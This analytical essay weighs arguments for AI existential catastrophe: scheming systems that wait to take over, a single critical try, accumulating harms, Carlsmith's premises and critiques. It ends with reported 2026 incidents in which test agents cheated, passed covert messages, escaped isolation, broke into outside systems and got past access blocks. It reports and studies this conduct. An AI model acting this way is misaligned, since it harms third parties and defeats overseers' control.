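Early schemers might also scheme badly. A reader in the *Irretrievability* discussion quoted the researcher Sam Marks, who expects that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it competently, which would give developers some chances to learn. A schemer may also have good reason to act before it is likely to succeed. For example, it might have a 10% chance of taking over today and a 30% chance of being replaced by its developers within the year. If its chance of success would rise to 50% after a year, provided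 it isn't replaced, waiting gives it a 35% chance overall, so it waits. If its chance would rise only to 12%, waiting gives it an 8.4% chance overall, so it does better to act now, even though it will probably fail.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's worry, gives a different reason to doubt that AI systems will lie in wait. He points out that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and that this training weeds out any system that hides what it can do. So before anyone has a system that can design a terrible weapon, they will have had one that did something slightly less impressive. This is a good argument against hidden abilities, but it has less force against hidden aims, because a system could do its best at every task its developers set and conceal only what it would do if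 it were free.

The MIRI essay raises a harder possibility, that a system may have nothing to hide until late in its development. Some problems may first appear when a system sees a real opportunity, such as a chance to kill and replace its programmers. A weaker system would then pass every honest test, including a perfect reading of its plans, because it has no such plan yet. Researchers could try to trigger these problems early, for instance by staging a fake opportunity. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help if they correctly predicted the dangerous problems, produced them in the laboratory, and found solutions that still worked outside it, but he doubts they will manage all three.

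If an early takeover attempt did fail, people would survive the harm and have good reason to learn from it. One commenter on *Irretrievability* doubted that even a failed takeover would lead to lasting precautions against the next one. This doubt is about how people would respond, so it connects the treacherous turn to the question of repair.

### One critical try

Yudkowsky's best-known linking premise is that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". He means the first time anyone operates an AI system at a dangerous level of intelligence, where a badly aligned system would kill everyone. One of his examples is a system that could design microscopic machines, get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to mix the ingredients. People can learn many things from weaker systems beforehand, but according to the MIRI essay, once the more powerful systems are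 running, nobody can learn from a sufficiently catastrophic error. He thinks most of the danger comes from this lack of retries, and that with unlimited retries people would work out how to align a superintelligence within a hundred years.

In the three-state model, this means that above some level of capability, damage is certain to become loss. Failures below that level stay as repairable as before. Yudkowsky also says he would gladly accept a powerful AGI that did some decisive piece of work with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, so he doesn't start from the idea that any flaw is fatal. Both he and Yampolskiy talk about having one chance, but Yampolskiy's demand for zero bugs over a century is far stricter than Yudkowsky's standard.

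Having only one chance isn't alarming by itself. Carlsmith gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water. If it contains a deadly poison, the drinker won't get to learn from the mistake, but people drink bottled water anyway because poison is so unlikely. People get only one chance with any existential risk, including those too remote to worry about. They also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, which worked because engineers had learned enough in less dangerous conditions. The argument therefore also needs some reason to expect that people won't learn enough from weaker AI systems to get it right the first time with dangerous ones.

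Christiano disagrees here. He accepts that there is a critical try and that an AI takeover could be abrupt and irreversible. But he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before the critical try. Christiano thinks researchers can learn a lot by studying small models that fail in the relevant ways and by testing whether they understand what goes on inside a system. He worries that nothing forces developers to do this work, since companies will probably be able to sell useful AI products without solving alignment. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

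Christiano also disputes the size of the jump. Yudkowsky describes going from a low to a high level of intelligence as a drastic change, after which old fixes may stop working. Christiano sees nothing in foreseeable methods that would require such a leap, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. He thinks that by the time an AI system could decisively overpower humanity with exotic technology, earlier systems would either have greatly advanced human research or have killed people in more mundane ways. The second possibility means that gradual progress could still be dangerous.

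Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the problems of superintelligence would first appear after systems had started to deceive their developers about their aims. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance, like any other problem. He thinks the later problems don't much change the overall chance of success, because researchers will die of deception if they fail to solve it, and if they do solve it, they can study the other problems while working with systems that aren't deceiving them.

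Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026 with three historical cases. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a battery software update that accidentally overwrote the software for pointing its antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and the engineers never regained contact. The Mars Observer probe disappeared after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel vapours had slowly leaked and built up in its pipes, a process that no test on Earth had reproduced. France spent years building the Maginot Line of fortifications using the lessons of the First World War, but the German army came through the Ardennes forest faster than French planners had thought possible.

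Yudkowsky uses the war to answer people who point out that some mistakes with a superintelligence would be survivable. France could lose many soldiers and skirmishes without losing the war, but it had only one try at the war as a whole. He calls it a fallacy of composition to conclude that the whole allows second chances because many of its parts do. He agrees, with some exasperation, that one can imagine an error that isn't severe, but he thinks this doesn't affect the main point.

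The fallacy is real, but it is an opposite fallacy to assume that any given mistake will lose a war because a war can be lost only once. As a commenter on *Irretrievability* observed, the German attack was also a single try, and it worked. Yudkowsky himself says that space probes launched by careful engineers succeed more often than not. He is more pessimistic about AI because NASA understood the physics of its probes almost perfectly, while AI companies understand very little of what happens inside their models. Having only one try determines how bad a failure would be, and this difference in understanding is supposed to make failure likely.

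Viking 1 is the most telling of his cases. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes that even if nobody can solve alignment, developers of early AGI can catch and correct misaligned models, and should make the safeguards for doing so a top priority. Viking 1 had a safeguard of that kind, and the repair destroyed it. Anyone relying on correction therefore has to consider whether the same fault could both cause the harm and disable the means of fixing it. A scheming AI system would try to do both.

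Several people in the discussion thought that the two sides now agreed in principle. Yudkowsky's defenders said he had never denied that people learn from weaker systems, only that they learn *enough*. Marks replied that the disagreement was about how much this preparation lowers the risk, and that nothing in the essay settled it.

A toy calculation shows how much the argument depends on the word. Suppose twenty separate problems could spoil the critical try, and work on weaker systems solves each of them independently with some probability.

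| Chance of surviving the critical try | If every unsolved problem is fatal | If one unsolved problem in ten is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the twenty has a 90% chance of being solved | 12% | 82% |
| Ten early problems have a 99% chance each, ten late ones 50% | 0.09% | 59% |

In the left-hand column, researchers who solve 90% of the problems have learned a great deal but probably die anyway. That supports Yudkowsky's view that learning something is different from learning enough. But the results are very different in the right-hand column, where the only change is how many of the remaining problems are fatal. Even with a single critical try, the argument still needs a premise about how many flaws in a dangerous system would kill everyone. The original argument lacked the same premise, and adding the single try moves the gap to a higher level of capability.

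There may be more than one critical try. A commenter on *Irretrievability* argued that whoever passes the first will keep facing more, so the chance of failure on the $n$th try would have to fall faster than $1/n$ for humanity to have any hope of avoiding disaster for ever. This is nearly the right condition, but the risks must add up to a finite total, and a few that fall slightly faster than $1/n$, such as $1/(n \ln n)$, do not. Marks expects the tries to end, either in catastrophe or when people hand over to AI systems that will manage the situation properly from then on. Another commenter replied that those systems would then have to keep building well-meaning successors for ever without a mistake.

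Some critical tries may also never happen. Carlsmith defines the critical try as the first moment when AI systems could take over if they chose to, and he separates several versions of it. One agent might be able to take over alone, or a group might be able to by coordinating. Or many agents might grab power at around the same time without coordinating, and together leave people with none. He thinks people have a reasonable chance of never letting a single agent get into that position. A group able to coordinate is harder to avoid, and uncoordinated agents acting within a short period are harder still, since cutting off communication between them wouldn't help. If the grabs for power are spread over a long period, people have time to deal with one before the next.

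### Harms that add up

Ordinary AI systems might be enough to cause a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions by ordinary AI systems gradually weaken the institutions that a society relies on to recover. Eventually some event triggers a collapse from which the society can't recover.

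One such premise is that harms people could repair one at a time still leave some damage behind, which makes the next harm harder to repair. The argument can then get from harm to catastrophe even if no single harm is catastrophic. The event that triggers the catastrophe may be one that the same society would have recovered from easily twenty years earlier.

The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible. Household devices are full of security holes, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger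 wars. Without the earlier problems, engineers would have restored the grid and the emergency would have ended.

This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, and each link in it could fail. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads fast, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most of the systems it disrupted recovered, and connections between countries also carried vaccines and money. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers have yet to build and validate models of these feedbacks.

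The premise holds only if damage accumulates faster than people recover from it. As a rough model, suppose a society has 100 points of capacity for repair and collapses if 60 are missing, and AI harms remove 6 points a year. If people restore a fifth of whatever is missing each year, the shortfall levels off at 30 points, and these harms alone never bring it to 60. If they restore only a twentieth, the shortfall passes 60 in the fourteenth year. Harms arrive at the same rate in both cases, so no one could distinguish the two societies by counting incidents.

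Even the society that keeps up has become more fragile. At the start, a shock has to remove 60 points to destroy it, but once the shortfall has levelled off, 30 is enough. If the sizes of shocks follow a power law with an exponent of 1, shocks of at least 30 points are twice as common as shocks of at least 60.

The best reply to the objection is that repair requires trust, money and working institutions, which are what the harms destroy. The model can include this by making the rate of repair fall in proportion to people's capacity, so that with half of it left they repair at half the rate. If harms remove 4 points a year, the shortfall still levels off, at about 28. If they remove 6, the shortfall keeps growing, and the society collapses in the thirty-fifth year. In the second case, the shortfall grows by only about a point a year between the twentieth and thirtieth years, so people living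 through that decade could easily believe that they were coping.

Kasirzadeh's sketch of the accumulative path also includes many local recoveries along a worsening trend, so a list of successful repairs would not refute the hypothesis. It would matter more whether recoveries were becoming less complete or taking longer.

A related idea is gradual disempowerment, named after a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. People lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI systems take over the work for which those institutions once needed people. There may be no accident for anyone to repair. Each step might look like an improvement to the people who take it, as when a company replaces a slow department with a fast system. The process could end in an existential catastrophe on the wide definition, but a loss of influence need not be permanent or deprive humanity of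 most of its prospects.

Carlsmith gives a more aggressive version, in which AI agents take power without working together. One escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, and some time later another does the same elsewhere. If agents escape often enough and people can't contain them, people could end up with no power at all, even if the agents were fighting each other. Whether this happens depends on the time between escapes. People may have fully regained control if the second escape comes six months after the first, but probably not if it comes a few days after.

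A commenter on *Irretrievability* proposed treating the subject as a problem in control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course. A system fails when it drifts off course faster than its controllers can correct it. Viking 1 was lost when the rate of correction fell to zero. Mars Observer drifted for eleven months with no sensor to detect the build-up of vapour, and France misjudged both how fast the Germans would come and how fast it could respond. Whether drift outpaces correction is a better question than whether harms accumulate, since some always do. It also applies to growing damage and to scheming systems, which would speed up the drift or interfere with the correction.

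### What each premise assumes

The premises lead to conflicting predictions about small harms. If damage grows with capability or weakens the means of repair, there should be many small harms on record, and they should become larger or harder to recover from. A competent schemer would leave almost no record. A quiet decade would therefore be evidence against accumulating damage, but it would provide little evidence about scheming. Someone who cites every incident and every absence of incidents as support for the same conclusion is not testing any of these premises.

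| Premise | About the flaw | About the system | About the world | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage grows with capability | Almost any flaw, if its effects scale up | Keeps gaining power or reach | Defences and repair grow more slowly than damage | Whether typical harms get larger each year, after allowing for better defences |
| The system waits | A long-term goal that disempowering people would serve | Understands its position, hides its aims and gains power | Nobody detects the aims in time, and waiting beats acting early | Whether systems behave differently when they think nobody is watching; clumsy early attempts at deception |
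| There is one critical try | Bad enough to be fatal in a powerful system | Able, alone or with others, to kill or disempower everyone | Lessons from weaker systems fall short | How often a fix that works on one generation of systems fails on the next |
| Repairable harms add up | Ordinary flaws in many systems | No exceptional power needed | Harms wear away the capacity for repair faster than people restore it | Whether recovery from similar incidents gets slower or less complete |

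## How do the main published arguments for AI catastrophe handle the step?

Evidence about scheming or about repair can change an argument only if the argument treats them as separate questions. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), one of the best-known arguments for AI catastrophe, does so. It splits the case into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

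| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
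| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over \$1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last two premises cover the step from harm to existential catastrophe. On Carlsmith's figures, there is a 13.5% chance of a trillion-dollar failure and a 38% chance (40% × 95%) that such a failure ends in existential catastrophe, so most such failures do not.

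A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. By the estimates Carlsmith cites, it is slightly more than the cost of Chernobyl and a sixteenth of the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. Countries have recovered from harms of that size, so he insists on the difference between this threshold and the disempowerment of everyone.

His third premise also avoids the slide from "flawed" to "unaligned" in the LessWrong argument. He asks only whether a system would seek power in the circumstances it actually meets, so a system whose only flaw is being slightly too polite would pass. He expects it to be very difficult to build a useful system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but he is much less sure how hard it is to prevent power-seeking in the circumstances the system actually meets.

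### Where the 40% comes from

Carlsmith can imagine AI systems stealing money, seizing infrastructure or manipulating people on a large scale, with humans containing each failure. A frightening incident might also lead to product recalls, new laws or an international ban that would have seemed unthinkable before. He points out that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, probably too much.

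He sees several ways this could fail. Capabilities might grow too fast for anyone to learn from the early incidents. Safer systems might cost more or do less, so that cautious developers fall behind reckless ones. Some misaligned systems might behave well long after their release and seek power only once other failures had thrown the world into disorder.

There is also reason to expect these harms to be unusually hard to repair, because a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it. The damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown is passive, even when it is hard to clean up, as radioactive contamination is. This supports a low chance of recovery, but only for systems that seek power. Damage from faulty medical software would be passive too, even if it reached a trillion dollars.

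By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his total to over 10%. He didn't say in the update which estimates had changed. If only one changed, it would have to be the third premise, that alignment is hard, or the fifth, that failures are hard to contain, and it would have to rise from 40% to about 78%. Raising any one of the other four to 100% would leave the product below 8%. Several estimates may instead have risen together. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith gave a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys the entire future of the human species. That claim is broader, because it has no deadline and isn't restricted to power-seeking systems.

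Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned his own probabilities to the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3% overall, then about 4% after deciding that his probability for the fourth premise was too low, according to the Alignment Newsletter. He attributed most of the difference from Carlsmith's estimate to his greater optimism about possible remedies.

Splitting an argument into premises can lower the probability people give its conclusion. They are reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. They may also fail to imagine properly what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith accepts the worry, and adds that the conclusion could be true even if some of his premises are false, which makes his 5% a lower bound.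 His overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high probabilities for all the premises.

As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He was trying to be consistent, so the agreement is weak confirmation. The shorter version skips the trillion-dollar step and goes directly from misaligned systems to existential catastrophe. A reader who disagreed with the 20% therefore couldn't tell whether they disagreed about how often such systems do serious damage or about how often people recover from it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which translates Carlsmith's premises into its own list of claims, separates disempowerment from existential catastrophe but also drops the dollar figure. Its claim about power-seeking is only that some misaligned systems will seek power to achieve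 their goals, which could mean trying to get a little more computing time.

### How misaligned is misaligned enough?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual case for the middle premises doesn't support anything as strong as disempowerment. Like Yudkowsky's case for scheming, it rests on instrumental convergence. Within that idea, Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

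- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power, or something like it, to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Thorstad calls the third claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and says the argument needs it. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The second claim doesn't imply the third either, since most people want to be paid but very few want to rule the world.

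Saying that the agents will be misaligned is not enough to fill the gap, because on the usual definitions, a system is misaligned if it has any goal that people would not want it to have. Misalignment in this sense is nearly inevitable, but it can be nearly harmless, as in Thorstad's example of a system that sets slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

He describes two kinds that would be bad enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent sees much less wrong with some forms of human disempowerment than it should. In *rapid swamping*, the agent cares so much about something else that an achievable amount of it would outweigh human disempowerment, even if the agent considers disempowerment very bad.

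The green-tea system shows how the second kind might arise from a small error. Suppose it considers disempowering humanity as bad as losing $10^{15}$ cups of tea, and that by taking over it could make eight billion people drink three extra cups a day. The extra tea, about 8.8 trillion cups a year, would outweigh the loss after 114 years. But if each further cup counts for less than the one before, the total may never outweigh the loss. Whether a slight overvaluation leads to swamping therefore depends less on its size than on whether the value keeps adding up without limit, and a system can be misaligned in either case.

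Writers who expect severe misalignment usually cite two problems. One is that developers reward the wrong thing. In a simulated garden, an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. The other problem is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training but not in a new setting. An agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to seek keys, and in a world full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

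Thorstad doesn't dispute that such errors happen and sometimes escape notice, but he doubts that they scale up. The examples come mostly from very simple systems that, unlike a language model trained on most of human knowledge, had no way to tell what people meant by the task. When he gave GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, the cancer goal and asked about infecting everyone, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also expects misgeneralisation to become rarer as developers train systems on a wider range of situations.

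That deals well with the machine that follows instructions too literally, but it doesn't show that a machine that understands morality will act on it. Carlsmith gives the example of a chess program built to lose. Making the program more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win, even after it learns what people mean by "good". A model's answer in a conversation is also weak evidence about its aims, because a badly misaligned model would have a reason to give the same answer. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to say so.

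The best reply on behalf of the power-seeking argument is that it doesn't need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit in full. Thorstad's version is about a wide range of agents, while Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises are about only some deployed systems, whose attempts to gain power add up. The argument would still hold if most AI systems had no interest in world domination, as long as a few did and nobody stopped them. Carlsmith also doesn't claim to have proved his third premise, which he thinks is more likely false than true.

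Thorstad could answer that even 40% is a lot for something that no existing example comes close to illustrating. He claims and shows only that the leading arguments don't establish the step, not that catastrophic goals are unlikely.

### Counting possible goals

Some theorists have tried to prove that artificial agents will seek power. Thorstad focuses on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and being switched off is a state it cannot leave. Turner and his colleagues ask what the agent would do if somebody shuffled the rewards among the states.

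In a simple case, an agent can either switch off or stay on and choose among nine other outcomes. If all ten outcomes have different rewards, switching off has the highest reward in only a tenth of the possible ways to assign those rewards. In this sense, most reward functions favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version, in which choices that keep more options open tend to be optimal. They conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

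Thorstad objects that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, so it explains why people couldn't easily stop an agent that was already pursuing something terrible, but not why the agent would pursue it. The result also depends on how the modeller draws the states. If the modeller replaces "off" with a network of 91 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever, the best reward lands on a sheep-counting state in 91 out of 100 shuffles of the rewards. On this objection, the theorem gives no better reason to expect agents to resist being switched off than to expect them to count sheep.

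His last objection is the most important one. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing can help, rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled the values a decent person places on those four acts, helping would rank highest in only a quarter of the arrangements. Yet it isn't luck that decent people help, because upbringing doesn't assign values by shuffling them, and neither does training. We could infer from the theorem how often dangerous goals arise only if training picked goals more or less at random, which is the point in dispute.

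### The quarrel over a book

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes it, they argue that life on Earth will end if companies such as OpenAI succeed in building AI that is smarter than humans at everything. This conclusion is much stronger than Carlsmith's and needs correspondingly stronger premises.

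Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives developers little control over what a system ends up wanting. They think a superintelligence with almost any strange collection of wants could satisfy those wants better in a world without people. They also repeat the point about the first critical try by comparing the task to landing a spacecraft on Mars. In that situation, Adler writes in a review that shares their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "you've only approximated the conditions in testing".

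The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a short review that the book treats evidence of imperfect alignment as evidence that alignment will fail catastrophically. When a chatbot flatters its users or makes threats, its developers haven't got exactly the behaviour they wanted, but that falls far short of showing that a later system would want to kill everyone.

A flaw is stronger evidence that training methods are dangerous if adequate methods would be unlikely to produce it. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that today's methods would produce catastrophic goals in a superintelligence. If such dangerous methods always led to flattering chatbots, and adequate methods did so 95% of the time, seeing a flattering chatbot should raise that estimate to only 20.8%. Now suppose a model deceives its developers to avoid being retrained. If dangerous methods would lead to that 90% of the time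 and adequate ones 30%, the estimate should rise from 20% to 43%. MacAskill's objection is right about flaws in general, since almost everyone expected some, but it is weaker against flaws that resemble the catastrophic kind.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, published a reply. Like Yudkowsky's defenders in the *Irretrievability* discussion, he said that the book treats work on today's AI systems as relevant but insufficient. He also argued that the reassuring story requires several things to go right, and that it's hard to be more than 90% confident in all of them, which would leave at least a 10% chance that racing to build superintelligence ruins the world.

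MacAskill answered that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance of ruin, and that he wasn't arguing against that figure. He puts the risk from AI at between 1% and 10%, depending on the definition, calls the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important", and wants people to have the option of slowing AI development. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident that all the available work will fall short, including work done with the help of AI systems and in extra time gained by keeping those systems under control. Another commenter responded by asking how anyone could be confident that the work will be enough.

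Both questions are fair, but only the first casts doubt on the claim in the book's title. If nobody can show that the work will be enough, the risk is uncertain, but the work could still succeed. For many decisions, an uncertain risk of that size is enough to act on. A researcher who took part in the exchange made much the same point, arguing that the weaker claims matter most for what people should do, but that the book's case rests on the stronger one.

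Other reviewers found the same gap between the case for serious risk and the case for near-certain death. The review *i enjoyed most of iabied* calls the book's first two parts the best explanation of misalignment risk for a general audience, but finds the thesis unpersuasive because the book leaves out crucial counterarguments. Collier's harsher review, *More Was Possible*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't fully explain some of their premises. According to Lawfare, the thesis depends on three questions that they haven't settled and perhaps can't: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

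Separating those questions makes near-certainty hard to reach. Someone who was 90% confident of the worst answer to each, given the others, would end up at 73%. A more optimistic writer on an online forum gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned, and a 30% chance that better methods then fail to fix it. Together these give about an 8% chance of catastrophe. The writer then counts near misses, in which an AI tries something terrible too early, as another way to avoid catastrophe. Yudkowsky would reply that this is the multiple-stage fallacy he describes, and that all the hopeful estimates could be wrong for the same reason. They could be, but he would need to identify that reason. The most likely candidate is the claim about what superintelligent systems will want, which MacAskill and Thorstad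 think has the weakest support.

### Two routes to permanent loss

All these arguments concern AI systems that act against people. In their preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also cover misuse, careless organisations and competition between developers. They insist that evidence for one step of a pathway isn't evidence for the rest, and that showing that AI could cause severe disruption is a weaker result than showing that it could cause extinction.

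In their sequence, a hazardous use of AI has real effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, recovery fails, and only then is the outcome existential. Even an unprecedented global disaster wouldn't automatically kill everyone, because people live in scattered places and in very different circumstances. Anyone who argues that a disaster would cause extinction therefore has to explain why people everywhere would fail to adapt and survive.

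Permanent loss can also come through gradual disempowerment, without a disaster at any point. If $C$ is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, $X$ an existential one, and $Q$ the chance that humanity avoids permanent loss after $C$, the total risk is

$$P(X) = P(C)\,(1-Q) + P(\text{no } C)\,P(X \mid \text{no } C).$$

The first term is the chance of a catastrophe times the chance that it leads to permanent loss. The second is the chance of permanent loss with no catastrophe before it. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate the total, but the second term can be the larger one, as some made-up figures show. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and people avoid permanent loss after 95% of catastrophes, the first term is 0.5%. If the other 90% of cases carry a 2% chance of permanent loss, the second term is 1.8%, so most of the risk is of permanent loss with no visible failure beforehand.

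Much of the disagreement between writers on AI risk is over the value of $Q$. If a system waits until it can win, or if the first critical try fails, $Q$ is close to zero because the catastrophe is itself the permanent loss. Yampolskiy's zero-bug standard makes sense only if $Q$ is close to zero for nearly every serious failure. Carlsmith's figures imply that $Q$ is 62% for a trillion-dollar failure.

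Past recoveries alone are a poor basis for estimating $Q$. As the preprint points out, the same institutions and infrastructure may serve both to prevent a catastrophe and to recover from one. If so, catastrophes will tend to happen where or when those institutions are already weak, and recovery will be less likely than the record of milder disasters suggests.

### Forecasts of catastrophe and of extinction

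The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked the same people to forecast both catastrophe and extinction. Some were experts on the risks, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Dividing the median forecast for extinction by the median forecast for catastrophe gives a rough chance of extinction, given a catastrophe.

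| Cause, by 2100 | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied chance of extinction, given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |

The two groups differed by a factor of almost six on the chance of an AI catastrophe, but by much less on how often one would kill everyone. Both thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors, but that an AI catastrophe was several times more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction. One would expect this if they thought that an AI system, unlike a bomb, might keep pursuing the survivors.

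The ratios are only approximate, because the median forecaster on one question need not be the median forecaster on the other. They also leave out permanent disempowerment without mass death, which is one reason they are lower than Carlsmith's 38%. The forecasts are also four years old. The tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many participants may since have revised their forecasts in both columns.

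## What do the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about harm and recovery?

The forecasters in that tournament had almost no record of harm by AI agents to work from, but a short one now exists. Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the ledger listed 59 incidents by the end of October 2026, all of them from July 2025 to September 2026.

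Three cases from 2026 are documented well enough to show what the AI agents did, how people found out and what they could repair. In each, an AI company was itself running the agents for training, testing or research, and the agents broke into outsiders' computers.

### Three cases

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

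Some agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for a way to cheat, they discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

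According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the agents got onto the internet through previously unknown flaws in the software service. They found Hugging Face users' login details, which were already public, and used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to get further in. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its dataset servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data, some of which they posted publicly.

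Hugging Face's engineers concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, in a reconstruction quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues think, from reading the agents' transcripts, that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. On either account, the harm was a side effect of trying to pass a test. One of the engineers told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and unethical. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack took part anyway.

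After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions stated that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests.

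The three models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share the fictional target's name, and continued after noting in its reasoning that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines. It reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then mistakenly concluded that the internet it had reached was fake. The newest model recognised that its target was real and stopped, but only after breaking in.

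The third case began on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia using the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes how the portal blocked some of the agent's requests and the agent got around the blocks, reaching non-public files. OpenAI said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The government first heard about the incident from OpenAI on 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

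| Case | What the agents harmed | Time to discovery | What people repaired | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Servers, login credentials, private code and data | Hugging Face noticed within days; OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began | Closed the entry points, rebuilt servers, replaced credentials | The agents had copied private data and code |
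| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | Credentials, a database with several hundred rows, 15 machines that ran the package | About three months for the earliest | The package came down after about an hour; repairs had started with two of the organisations by 30 July | The exposure of the data |
| Medicare statistics portal | Non-public files | The government found out after 84 days | A minister asked for the data to move to a better-protected platform | The exposure of the files |

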